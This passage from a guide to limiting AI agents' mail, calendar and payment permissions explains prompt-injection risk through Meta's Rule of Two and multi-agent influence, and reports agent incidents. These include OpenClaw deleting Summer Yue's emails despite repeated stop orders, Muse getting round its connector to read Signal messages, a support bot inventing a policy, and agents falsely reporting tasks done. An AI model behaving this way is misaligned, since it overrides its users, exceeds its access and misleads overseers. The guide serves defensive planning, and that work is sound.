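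Refunds, cancellations and other remedies can reduce these losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measure each action by its residual loss, which is what remains after these remedies. In their simulation, they assume that a company recovers 75% of an order's value on average. To be cautious, they count the loss on each order as 52% of its value, which the residual loss should exceed only 5% of the time.

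Under the same assumptions, the distributor's $200,000 of wrong payments would result in an average net loss of $50,000, or $104,000 on the cautious estimate. The percentages behind these figures are simulation inputs, not measurements of how much real firms recover from misdirected payments.

A repeated fault can also make recovery harder. If 100 payments go to the same fraudster, the fraudster may empty the account before the bank can act. In one test by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, a shared cause reduced average recovery from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs under a budget that treated them as independent. At 25% recovery, the distributor would lose $150,000 of its $200,000.

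### Why permissions need to be assessed together

The calculations so far treat each permission separately, but one permission can change the exposure that another creates. Suppose the distributor's agent pays a supplier's invoice into the wrong account. The supplier writes to the accounts mailbox to ask where the money is, and the clerk finds the mistake.

If the agent also answers email unattended, it may see that the payment is marked complete and tell the supplier that the money has been sent. Its permission to send messages would then delay the discovery of a payment fault. If the delay grew from two days to 20, the exposure would rise from $200,000 to $2 million. An agent that can also delete or filter mail might remove the supplier's complaint before anyone sees it.

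Combinations of permissions also matter when somebody attacks the agent deliberately. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for limiting the damage from prompt injection. Meta advises that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse such attacks, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any session:

- **Untrusted input:** it can process material from sources that the firm has no reason to trust.
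- **Sensitive access:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **External or state-changing action:** it can communicate with outsiders or change something.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message with a planted instruction to forward private messages to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant can read the spam, open the private messages and send email. The developer could prevent it by accepting mail only from trusted senders, removing access to sensitive data, or requiring a person to check outgoing messages. Meta says an agent that needs all three abilities in one session should not operate autonomously and should have human approval or another reliable check.

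The distributor cannot easily remove the first two properties. Its agent has to read messages from outside the company, and a criminal could control even a familiar supplier's account. The agent also needs invoices and payment records to answer questions. The distributor therefore has to restrict what the agent can send or change.

At the drafting stage, the clerk applies this restriction by sending each reply herself. With Microsoft mail, the administrator should also switch off the connector's delete action, because the drafting scope allows deletion. If permissions are granted in the usual order, the agent has all three properties once it can change records without approval, even if it cannot yet send messages.

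Withdrawing a permission during a session may not remove the risk. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) note in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that information stays in an agent's context after the agent loses access to its source. In their proposal, a session keeps every property it has acquired until the system discards the context, including any stored memory. If the distributor's agent has already read an invoice containing a malicious instruction, disconnecting the mailbox before giving the agent permission to pay would not remove that instruction from its context.

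Parkinson and colleagues would also increase the penalty for each extra permission as an agent approaches a forbidden combination. They multiply the permission's penalty by 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the forbidden properties that the session already has. For the Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would give the session all three. The penalty is meant to discourage unnecessary access, not to estimate financial loss. The proposal is untested, but it accounts for the greater danger of letting an agent send messages after it has read private records.

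The Rule of Two developed partly from the work of Simon Willison, a software developer who had warned about combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. In *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's addition of state-changing actions, because his own warning covered only data theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and state-changing action "safe". An agent with both could still do harm without access to private data.

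Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without such access could change things only in places such as an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

The rule therefore depends on how a firm defines a sensitive system. Suppose the distributor's agent could read and reply to new messages but could not open older mail or payment records. An administrator who thought only about confidential data might decide that the agent had two of the three properties. But a criminal could still persuade it to send an email from the company's real address confirming false bank details. Under Ayzenberg's broader definition, the company's mail system is sensitive, so the agent has all three.

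Software that filters out malicious instructions would be a weak substitute for these restrictions. Willison cites tests from October 2025 in which researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. If the distributor had a payment agent that read only trusted internal records, the agent could satisfy the rule and still pay 100 invoices incorrectly.

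### Least autonomy

The Rule of Two applies to one agent at a time, but one agent's work can affect what another does. Suppose the distributor uses one agent to read supplier mail and update supplier records, and another to pay invoices using those records. If a false email leads the mail agent to change a bank account number, the payment agent may send money to a criminal without reading the email.

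Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege can miss two risks of this kind. Composition occurs when an agent extends its reach through other agents it can influence, as in the bank account example. Gatekeeping occurs when an agent controls access it does not have itself. If the payment agent pays every invoice the mail agent marks as checked, the mail agent effectively controls $100,000 of payments a day without permission to pay.

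Parisel's theory turns these ideas into a test that a firm can apply to all its agents together. It uses the following definitions:

- **Blast radius** is a measure of the distance between two actions. Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then departments and smaller groups, and individual resources at the bottom. For actions on different resources, the distance is *F* ÷ 2^(2*D* + 1). *D* is the depth of the smallest group that contains both resources, and *F* is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.
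- **Influence potential** applies when one agent can write to a resource that another reads, or when the two can communicate directly. With a shared resource, it is the largest blast radius between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. With direct communication, it covers all of both agents' actions.
- **The influence graph** is a diagram with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the influence potential reaches a threshold chosen by the firm.
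- **Effective autonomy** is everything an agent can do itself, plus everything that can be done by the agents it reaches through the arrows.
- **Collusion** is a warning about connected agents and does not require any intention to cooperate. It applies if one agent controls another's access and either of them can influence the other. It also applies if their connections link parts of the company that should remain separate.

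A group of agents meets the least autonomy condition if no agent's effective autonomy includes two actions further apart than a set limit, the firm has explicitly allowed every arrow in the graph, and there is no collusion warning.

In one of Parisel's examples, an agent writes evidence that a second agent uses to decide whether to grant the first agent's request. Each agent's permissions are narrow enough on their own, but the first can influence the decision about its own access. The distributor would have the same problem if one agent approved payments based only on summaries written by the agent that requested them.

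The theory's main weakness is its assumption that distance in the company's structure is a good guide to danger. Parisel's example uses a threshold of 0.21875, the distance between certain sensitive resources in finance and engineering. Any two resources within finance are at most 0.0625 apart. If the distributor adopted the same structure and threshold, its supplier records, invoices and payments would all belong to finance, so the graph would have no arrow from the mail agent to the payment agent. The collusion check follows only the arrows, so it would miss the route from a false email to a payment. A lower threshold would reveal the route, but the firm would first have to realise that permissions within one department could be dangerous.

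Blast radius also does not depend on what an action does. The distance between reading a supplier record and deleting it is zero because both involve the same resource. Parisel acknowledges this limitation and notes that the model does not cover financial loss, the order of events or delays in withdrawing access.

The model can also overstate risk. It counts everything a connected agent can do toward the first agent's effective autonomy, even if the connected agent checks its instructions independently. Parisel intends this as a cautious way to find arrangements that need review. The firm has to choose the thresholds itself, and Parisel leaves tests of the model's accuracy to future work.

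For a small firm, the underlying question is more useful than the score. The distributor could list all the information each agent can change, who or what relies on it, and what could happen as a result. The mail agent's permission to edit bank details would then count towards the $200,000 payment exposure, even though the agent cannot make payments.

### Costs that the formulas leave out

Some harm is hard to measure in dollars. If 160 suppliers receive a message wrongly saying their payments will be late, they may suspect that the distributor is running out of money and demand payment in advance. The harm may also grow faster than the number of messages, because one supplier might dismiss a strange email as a mistake, but many suppliers who compare notes could lose confidence in the company.

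Disclosing confidential information may be impossible to reverse. If the agent sends one supplier's prices to a competitor, the distributor cannot make the competitor forget them. A single message is enough to disclose the prices, so a quick response may achieve little. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that companies may need separate budgets for financial loss, data exposure and harm to reputation, because one figure cannot represent them all.

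The formulas can also give the wrong answer when the error rate varies between tasks. Suppose that every day the distributor receives 49 ordinary invoices of $1,000 each and one unusual invoice for $51,000. The average is still $2,000. If the agent handles every ordinary invoice correctly but gets the large one wrong half the time, its overall error rate is still 1%. The formula gives an expected loss of $1,000 a day, but the true figure is $25,500. The distributor should therefore estimate the error rate and cost separately for large or unusual invoices.

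## Granting access to read and change mail and calendars

Read access carries two risks. A mailbox contains the means of getting into other accounts, and private information can leak through any channel the agent can write to. The formulas for expected loss and exposure would miss both and put the risk of a read-only agent at zero, because it makes no wrong payments and sends no wrong messages.

### What a mailbox reveals besides its messages

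Most online services treat control of an email address as proof of identity. When somebody asks to reset a password, the service emails a link to the registered address, and whoever opens that link can choose a new password. Many services also email a one-time code when a person signs in. An agent that can read the mailbox can read these links and codes, and if it also has a web browser, it can use them.

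Instinct, a personal assistant from the company Spear Street Technology, can finish a booking by fetching a one-time code from the user's Gmail, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table*, a post on a compliance company's blog. This helps the user, but the booking service sends the code to check that it is dealing with the owner of the inbox, and the agent passes that check using only its permission to read mail. The same method would work with any other service that emails codes to that address.

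In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, co-founder of the identity security company Descope, calls email access particularly dangerous because an agent with access to an inbox could reset the passwords for its owner's banking and shopping accounts. Descope sells products that address such risks, but a firm can check his claim by looking at what arrives in its own mailbox.

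The distributor's accounts mailbox is probably the registered address for several suppliers' ordering portals. If a portal rejected the agent's login, the agent could request a password reset, open the emailed link and sign in, even though nobody had given it access to the portal. It could do this just to finish its task, without any attacker being involved. The emailed link would not be enough if the portal also required a code from an authenticator app or a physical security key.

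Before connecting the agent, the administrator should search the mailbox for password resets and sign-in codes to find the accounts that send them there. The firm can then move those accounts to an address the agent cannot read. For any account that has to stay, it can add a second check that does not use email. If the agent does not need a web browser, the administrator should not give it one.

### How private information leaves a read-only connection

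Shane Mac, the chief executive of a startup, gave an agent he named "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts. He connected a second agent, "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack workspace. Both agents ran on SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. Mac believed he had kept his personal and work affairs separate.

In an article republished by Mint, Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal reported on a man who had used a personal agent since August without any trouble. Then an employee alerted him to a message in the team's Slack. Personal CFO had posted his checking and savings balances, the construction costs of a house project, and his recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance.

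Mac said the agent had mishandled an ambiguous instruction and confused chat groups with similar names. The Grok Bot team told him that it had fixed the problem. Mac's account explains why the agent chose the wrong chat, but not why an agent meant for his bank accounts could post to the company's Slack at all. The read-only limit worked, since no money moved, but it applied only to the agent's actions at the bank.

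A firm that gives an agent access to private data should therefore also list every place where the agent can write. Email replies and chat messages are obvious, but calendar invitations, shared documents and web forms also carry text to other people. Suppose the distributor's agent posts a daily summary of unpaid invoices to a staff channel called "accounts", and the distributor has another channel called "accounts-suppliers" that outside companies can read. If the agent picked the wrong channel, every supplier could see what the distributor owes the others. The connector should let the agent post only to the staff channel, which the administrator should specify by its internal identifier rather than its name.

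The administrator can test the separation by telling the agent to post "test" in a channel it should not be able to reach. If the message appears, the agents or channels have different names but are not actually separated.

An agent's maker can also keep a firm's information after the firm disconnects the agent. Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, reported that the assistant Instinct summarised some of her emails three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account. AI Incident Database's *Instinct*, an entry in a public catalogue of reported AI failures, explains that the assistant had kept copies for later searches. The last stored email dated from before the disconnection, so the case does not show that Instinct could still open her mailbox. Before connecting a mailbox, a firm should find out what copies the agent's maker keeps and how to delete them.

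### Choosing what the agent can read

The most important choice is which mailbox to connect. Even the distributor's service account, which reaches only the accounts mailbox, exposes everything in that mailbox, including old disputes, bank details and anything staff have forwarded there.

Google offers no Gmail scope that limits an agent to a single label or a range of dates. The firm can instead create a second mailbox, add a rule that copies incoming invoices into it, and connect the agent only to that mailbox. The mail service then enforces the limit. This works well for an agent that enters invoices into the accounting system, but it would not suit the distributor's first task, because an agent that drafts replies has to see the suppliers' questions.

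The agent must not be able to change this arrangement. An agent that reads invoices doesn't need the `gmail.settings.basic` scope, which would let it edit filters, or `gmail.settings.sharing`, which covers sensitive settings, including who can manage the mailbox.

A date limit reduces how much a single leak could reveal. If the distributor's mailbox holds five years of mail at the current volume, it contains about 162,500 messages, counting only outgoing messages and supplier invoices. The last 60 working days account for 7,800 of them, or about 5%. The firm could move everything older to an archive account that the agent cannot open, but the clerk would then have to look up last year's price agreements herself. A date limit does not protect against password resets, because a reset link is always new.

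Some tasks do not require the text of messages. The `gmail.metadata` scope shows labels and headers, such as the sender, date and subject line, but not the body. That is enough for an agent that warns the clerk when a supplier has waited three days for an answer. Withholding the body also keeps most password reset links from the agent, although some services put the sign-in code in the subject line. Google still places this scope in its restricted category, alongside the scope for reading whole messages.

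Calendars need the same care, since event titles can reveal medical appointments, job interviews or a meeting with a lawyer. An agent that only has to find a free hour can use the scope that shows only free and busy times. If staff also want help with their personal calendars, they should use a separate agent with its own connections and stored memory, and the administrator should check what each agent can reach.

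These choices have little effect if the agent can read the screen. A Meta employee complained that Muse, the company's personal agent, had reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had not connected. Reuters then tested Muse. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!* reports that the agent bypassed its own connector tool and used permissions users had granted during setup. On an Android phone, it read the message from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and accessibility settings. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

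Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. This is consistent with what Reuters found, because permission to see notifications includes the text of any message that appears in them. Apple has since restricted the method that worked on its laptops. An employer should still check whether any agent on a work computer or phone has access to the screen, notifications or accessibility settings, because such an agent may be able to read company mail without connecting to the mailbox.

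Users also face steady pressure to connect more sources. Jesse Levey, the founder of a health startup, tried to have Muse manage his three children's activities, but the information was spread across email, texts, WhatsApp and, by his guess, 65 different apps. He gave up on Muse and asked Claude for a more powerful agent, and Claude suggested hiring a part-time household manager. An office has a similar problem when delivery dates are in a courier's portal and payment terms are in somebody's private notes. Having a clerk copy the one missing fact into a shared record is often safer than connecting the agent to another system.

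### Changes to mail

Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained* notes that filing and labelling messages requires permission to modify mail. Gmail's scope for this also allows sending messages and moving them to the trash, so the administrator has to choose which actions to enable. How hard each action is to undo is a useful guide. The table lists common changes to a Google mailbox, with recovery periods from Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*.

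| Change | How to undo it | What the firm may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft | Delete it | Nothing, unless somebody sends it |
| Add or remove a label | Reverse the change, if a record exists | Time spent finding the affected messages |
| Archive a message | Move it back to the inbox | Time, if nobody sees the message |
| Move a message to the trash | The user can restore it for 30 days, and an administrator for 25 days after that | The message, after 55 days |
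| Delete a message permanently | An administrator can restore it for 25 days | The message, after 25 days |
| Delete a draft or a label | An administrator cannot restore it | The text of the draft, or the way the label grouped messages |

Drafts and labels appear at both ends of the table because creating them is harmless but deleting them may be permanent. If the agent cleared out old drafts and deleted a reply about a disputed invoice that the clerk had spent an hour writing, Google's recovery tool would not bring it back. If it deleted a label called "Disputed", the messages would survive but the firm would no longer know which ones were in dispute. The agent should be able to change only the drafts it has created and should not be able to delete labels.

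Archiving takes a message out of the inbox without removing it from the mailbox, so the harm comes from delay. If the distributor's agent wrongly archived every new invoice for two days, 100 invoices worth $200,000 would disappear from the clerk's view. The firm would still have the money and the invoices, but some suppliers would be paid late. Marking messages as read can have the same effect, because many people use unread messages as a to-do list.

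Whether a deleted message can be recovered depends on how soon somebody notices it is missing. If the agent moves a supplier's message to the trash on 1 March, the clerk can restore it until 31 March, and an administrator can restore it until 25 April. If the firm discovers the deletion at a monthly check 20 working days later, 28 calendar days have passed and the clerk has two days left to restore the message. If nobody notices until the supplier raises a dispute in May, neither the clerk nor the administrator can restore it.

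If the agent permanently deletes a message, the clerk loses the 30 days in which she could have restored it herself. Only the broadest Gmail scope allows permanent deletion, so the distributor should refuse any connector that requires that scope.

Companies that use Google Vault, a service for retaining records, may be able to find deleted messages after these periods end. They can export the messages but cannot put them directly back into the mailbox. Google's recovery tool also cannot restore messages deleted from the spam folder, which matters if the agent is responsible for retrieving supplier mail wrongly marked as spam.

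A firm that uses Microsoft mail should look up the retention settings for its mailboxes before it grants `Mail.ReadWrite`, since that scope allows deletion. It should also delete a test message and a test calendar event, then try to restore them, which takes a few minutes and shows whether the staff know how.

### Calendar edits and invitations

A change to an event with no guests is usually easy to reverse if somebody knows the old details. But if the agent moves a reminder to pay a tax bill from the 5th to the 15th, the calendar may show only the new date, so the connector should record the previous time, title and notes whenever the agent edits an event.

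A calendar invitation is also an outbound message, because the calendar service normally emails each guest the event's title, time and notes, all of which the agent can write. An agent with permission to edit a calendar but not to send mail can therefore still write to a supplier. If it invites the supplier to an event titled "Call about your late payment", the supplier will normally receive those words by email.

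Later changes to an event produce messages too. If the agent moves a weekly call with eight suppliers, all eight may receive a notice, and the change may apply to every future call in the series. Deleting the event sends cancellations. The clerk can recreate it, but the guests then receive a new invitation and have to accept again. The distributor should therefore apply the same approval setting to any event with an outside guest as it does to sent messages. Otherwise, it could start sending messages by accident when it enables calendar editing.

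Access to a calendar does not guarantee that an agent will use it properly. Annica Benning, a communications professional, asked Instinct, an AI agent, to handle her dinner reservations during a trip to New York. It booked a table for an evening when she already had plans, which she said it had information about. At her request, the agent cancelled the table and persuaded the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. The connector could have caught the conflict with a simple check that refuses a new event when the person is already busy.

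Agents also make mistakes about who is coming. Shalini Dinesh used Muse to organise her son's birthday party, and it merged two children who had the same first name. She said it also looked for a clear yes or no and missed replies such as "Oh great, see you there". Dinesh checked the list and corrected it. An office agent should identify guests by their full email addresses, since the distributor could easily deal with people called Sarah at two suppliers.

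### The deletion of Summer Yue's emails

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted email in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Her job involves making AI systems behave as people intend. OpenClaw had also flooded Chris Boyd's contacts with messages.

The agent had worked well for weeks on what Yue called a "toy inbox". She then used it on her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she later called this a "rookie mistake" and said the earlier success had made her overconfident.

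Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session fills the window, the runtime condenses the earlier text so that work can continue, which is called compaction. Yue said that her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

The agent then began deleting messages. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows it running commands on her computer to search the inbox and move messages to the trash. In comments among the commands, the agent proposed trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep, and wrote "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

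Yue was following this on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capital letters, at 6:03. The agent kept deleting. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down all its processes, which ended the deletion.

When she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did, and that it had violated the instruction by trashing and archiving hundreds of emails without showing her a plan. This seems to contradict her explanation that compaction had removed the instruction, but the reply is weak evidence because she had repeated the instruction in her question.

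A leftover instruction to "be proactive" could also have made the agent more likely to act once it had lost the order to wait. Yue said she had removed every such instruction she could find in the agent's files. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added that she might have missed something and had not yet worked that part out.

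Yue did not say in these exchanges whether she recovered the emails. The commands were for Gmail, and the agent reported moving messages to the trash, so she probably had 30 days to restore them. She would still have had to distinguish the messages it had wrongly trashed from those she had deleted herself.

AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* includes two similar reports involving other agents. In one, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a founder's home directory. In the other, the same model reportedly deleted an engineer's production database. These individual reports don't show how often such deletions happen.

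### Written instructions and enforced limits

Yue's order to wait and her four messages from the phone were all text in the agent's context, so they could work only if the model read them and complied. Shutting down the processes worked because it did not depend on the model.

She wanted suggestions, so the agent did not need permission to delete anything. With `gmail.readonly`, it could have read the inbox and listed the messages it would remove. If it had lost the same instruction and tried to delete them, Gmail would have returned an error each time.

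After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory file, requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. This rule is also text, which the runtime may include in the model's context more reliably than an old chat message. It could reduce mistakes, but the agent would still have permission to delete the inbox.

"Confirm before acting" can describe two different arrangements. In a chat message, it is an instruction to the model to wait. In an approval setting, it can make the runtime hold each call until a person confirms it, whatever the model has read. An administrator who hears that an agent "always asks first" should find out which arrangement the firm has. The simplest test is to tell the agent to archive a harmless message without asking, which will succeed only if the rule was just an instruction.

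Some products put a separate program between the agent and the outside world. Financial Express' *Meta Muse* (2026) describes Sentinel, a component of Meta's agent that checks sensitive actions, such as sending an email, before they proceed. Such a check is stronger than an instruction because the agent does not make the decision. But it covers only the actions the maker counts as sensitive, and it works only if the agent has no way around it, as Muse's access to Signal messages showed.

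The same distinction applies to prompt injection. An agent that lacks permission for an action can't take it, whether it has forgotten its instructions, misunderstood them or followed somebody else's.

### Limits on bulk changes

Scopes can prevent a type of action, but they do not limit how often an agent performs it. No Gmail scope allows an agent to archive 50 messages a day but not 5,000. A firm that wants such a limit has to set it in the connector or ask a developer to place a small program between the agent and the mail service. That program should hold the access token and pass on only the calls that meet the firm's rules. If the agent has its own copy of the token and can run commands, as Yue's agent could, it can call the mail service directly.

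The distributor receives 50 invoices a day, and its agent files each one as it arrives. The following limits would leave room for that work:

- The agent cannot delete messages. It moves them to a folder called "To delete", and the clerk looks through the folder before emptying it each week.
- It needs approval to change more than 10 messages in one request. Normal filing involves one message at a time, so a larger request deserves a look.
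- It can change no more than 60 messages a day, including those it changes one by one.
- Any request for approval must list the exact messages. A rule such as "everything older than 15 February" does not tell the clerk how many messages it covers.
- It can edit up to five calendar events a day, but needs approval to change a recurring series or an event with outside guests.
- When it reaches a limit, it stops until a person has looked at what it did.

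The program has to count messages rather than tool calls, since one call may change many messages. It also has to keep its count outside the agent's context, so compaction or a restart does not reset it.

With the daily limit, a repeated fault that lasted two days could affect at most 120 messages. Without it, the agent could work through all 162,500 messages in the mailbox. The limit matters more for an agent than for an employee because an agent works faster. Yue was watching and objected within a minute of asking what was happening, but she could not use her phone to stop the deletion. A clerk who checks the mailbox every hour would have even less chance of limiting the damage.

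The distributor will sometimes need to exceed these limits, for example when it reorganises several years of invoices. The clerk can then approve a single larger batch, starting with a few dozen messages that she checks by hand. She should not raise the daily limit for this, because people often forget to lower it again. Weeks of success on a small mailbox would not justify a higher limit either, since a small mailbox may never fill the agent's context window.

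Before the agent changes a message, the program should record the message's identifier, labels, folder and read status. The clerk can then restore the mailbox to its earlier state without guessing which changes were the agent's and which were hers. The agent should not be able to edit or delete this record.

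## Letting an agent send messages on its own

Staff can put back a message that the agent misfiles, but the distributor cannot correct a sent message once it is in somebody else's mailbox. If the agent promises payment on the wrong Friday, the supplier may release its next delivery relying on that date, or forward the email to its bank or lawyer. The supplier may also reply with a question, and the agent may then repeat the mistake in more detail.

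### Why a sent message is hard to take back

Recalling an email rarely works. Outlook's recall function reaches only mailboxes in the sender's own organisation, so it might retrieve a mistaken reminder to the firm's own warehouse but not a mistaken reply to a supplier. Gmail's "Undo send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds. That gives a person time to catch a typo, but it doesn't help a firm when nobody is watching its agent.

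The firm usually has to send a correction instead. This can fix a wrong date if the supplier reads it in time, but it cannot undo a disclosure and may draw attention to it. In November 2025, Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, described two emails he had received. According to The Week's *"It was my fault" AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho's Vembu* (2025), a startup founder asked in the first whether Zoho would buy the company, and named a competing bidder and the price it had offered. In the second, the founder's "browser AI agent" apologised for disclosing confidential information and added that "it was my fault as the AI agent". Vembu might have doubted the rival bid until the agent called it confidential.

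The story rests only on Vembu's post. Business Today notes that he did not name the founder or the company, and it is unclear whether an agent wrote the first email. Some readers suspected a bluff that used the agent as an excuse. The agent's admission is weak evidence, because a language model can apologise for something it did not do. The Hans India's *AI Agent Leaks Startup's Confidential Deal* adds that the founder had not reviewed the apology, but Vembu's quoted words do not show this.

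Corrections can also become a nuisance. Willison quotes an account of a 2026 experiment in which an agent often responded to its mistakes by sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. He argues that people running such experiments should review outbound actions that affect others. If the distributor's agent discovers that it has sent a wrong message, it should alert the clerk and stop writing to that supplier until she has dealt with the mistake.

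Users can lose trust in an agent that sends an email without asking, even if the email is harmless. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that the assistant Instinct had emailed someone from her account without checking with her first (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1674*, 2026). She called the email innocuous but disconnected the assistant from her mail. Instinct's operator later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. The only account of what happened is Stanton's, and the entry does not give her settings, so it is unclear whether the agent broke a rule or she had never set one.

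In the opinion article *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026), who heads an AI governance organisation, uses the case to argue that permission to read an inbox should not automatically include permission to send from it. A firm can apply the same principle to different kinds of sending, for example by letting an agent remind colleagues without letting it write to strangers.

### Five stages of sending

The distributor could widen the agent's permission to send in five stages.

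| Stage | Typical error | How it shows | Limit that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders to colleagues | Wrong person or date, or too many reminders | A colleague complains, usually the same day | Named staff only, and one reminder per task per day |
| Replies to known contacts | A wrong promise, or one supplier's details sent to another | The supplier queries it, or the promised date passes | Replies only to the listed address that wrote, with fixed wording for payment dates |
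| Replies to anyone | An invented answer to an unfamiliar question | A complaint, sometimes in public | An acknowledgement only, with the question passed to the clerk |
| First contact | A message that the recipient did not want | Annoyance, or no reply at all | A person chooses each recipient |
| Bulk campaigns | One mistake repeated to the whole list | A burst of replies after every message has gone | A person checks the text and the list, and a small batch goes first |

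Reminders to colleagues are a sensible place to start because colleagues know what the agent is and can ask the clerk about anything odd. The administrator should still check the company's group addresses. An address such as "warehouse-all" may include an outside haulier, and a rule that permits every address at the company's own domain would allow messages to reach the haulier.

Most of the distributor's 80 daily messages belong to the second stage. Suppliers will probably query a payment date that is too late, but they have little reason to question one that is too early, so that error may stay hidden until the money fails to arrive. An agent may also make false claims. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with tools including email, found that the agents misrepresented people's intentions and authority, and often reported requests as complete when they were not. The distributor's agent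 could tell a supplier that the finance manager has approved an invoice she has never seen. The program that sends the message should check such claims against the accounting system.

An agent that can reply to anyone will get questions for which the firm has prepared no answer. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, were logged out when they switched devices. Fortune reported that users who contacted support received an email from "Sam" calling this expected behaviour under a new login policy. Sam was an AI agent that had invented the policy. According to eWeek, the email described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", though eWeek took the wording from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

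Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, then wrote on Reddit that the company had no such policy. His statement makes the evidence for this case stronger than for the Zoho one, although there is no reliable count of the reported subscription cancellations. Cursor could have prevented the error by requiring the agent to quote a published policy or pass the question to a person. A list of permitted recipients would not have prevented it, since these were real customers with a reasonable question.

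An accurate, polite message can still be a mistake when an agent sends it to someone it has never contacted before. AI Village is a public experiment, run by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals. Around 25 December 2025, their goal was to perform random acts of kindness. Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious to receive an email from one of the agents thanking him for his contributions to computing, according to Willison, who investigated the incident.

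According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents took their goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". After two other well-known programmers complained, the agents switched to an opt-in system. Nobody had told the agents whom to contact or how many people. The distributor would leave out the same details if it told its agent to "find a cheaper haulier". A safer instruction would name five hauliers and ask for one message to each.

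An agent can also make first contact by phone. Vogel reports that a personal agent, without authorisation, called a bank to file a complaint. A limit on email would not have stopped the call, so the administrator's list of places where the agent can write should also cover phone calls.

In a bulk campaign, the agent can finish sending before anyone reads the first reply. Suppose the distributor wants to tell 1,500 customers about new delivery charges. If the agent first writes to 30 of them and waits a day, an error in the shared text reaches 2% of the list. This test is much less likely to catch errors that affect only a few customers. If the agent gets the charge wrong for one customer in 100, a random batch of 30 has about a 26% chance of including such an error. Raising that chance to 95% would take a batch of about 300. The clerk should therefore choose the 30 herself and include the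 awkward cases, such as overseas addresses and customers with special terms.

### Limits on recipients, wording and speed

Many products let an administrator limit an agent's email to a list of domains. Tines, which sells automation software, offers such a list for automated messages. Sluice's *Recipient Rules*, documentation for a product that checks agents' email, describes separate rules for the To, CC and BCC fields and a cap on the number of recipients per email. Sluice applies these rules at the mail server, outside the agent, but leaves them off until a firm configures them.

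Permitting a whole domain is often too broad. If one small supplier uses a Gmail address, permitting `gmail.com` lets the agent write to anyone with a Gmail account, so the distributor should list full addresses for such suppliers. It also has to prevent the agent from changing the list. If the sending program takes permitted addresses from the supplier records, an agent that can edit those records can add a recipient.

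Neither type of list stops the agent from sending one supplier's prices to another, because both suppliers are permitted recipients. A rule that allows replies only to the person who wrote prevents some of these leaks, but the program has to check the reply's final address, because an email can carry a "Reply-To" address that differs from the visible sender's, and replies normally go there.

Fixed templates limit what the agent can write. For a payment query, the agent could choose a template that confirms receipt of an invoice and gives its scheduled payment date. The program fills in the invoice number and date from the accounting system, so the model can't invent a date. The agent can still choose the wrong template or invoice, and a template with a free-text box brings back most of the original risk.

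An agent's sending rate needs both an hourly and a daily limit. The distributor's 80 daily messages come to about 10 an hour over an eight-hour day, so a limit of 20 an hour leaves room for a busy morning. But an agent that runs all night could still send 480 messages in 24 hours, six times the normal number. A daily limit of 100 would prevent that. The earlier estimate of 160 wrong messages in two days assumed normal volume. With the daily limit, the total over those two days can't exceed 200, even if the agent sends as many messages as it can.

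The program should count recipients as well as messages, because 20 emails with 50 people copied on each can reach 1,000 people. A limit for each recipient is also useful, because two automatic systems can answer each other indefinitely. For example, an agent might reply to an out-of-office notice, and its reply might trigger another notice. A maximum of three messages a day to one address would end the exchange.

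The firm should set these limits itself rather than rely on its mail provider. Google allows a paid Workspace account to send 2,000 messages a day, 25 times the distributor's normal volume. AgentMail, which sells mailboxes for agents, advertises that it has no restrictive sending limits. A firm that moves its agent to such a service could lose a cap it had never noticed.

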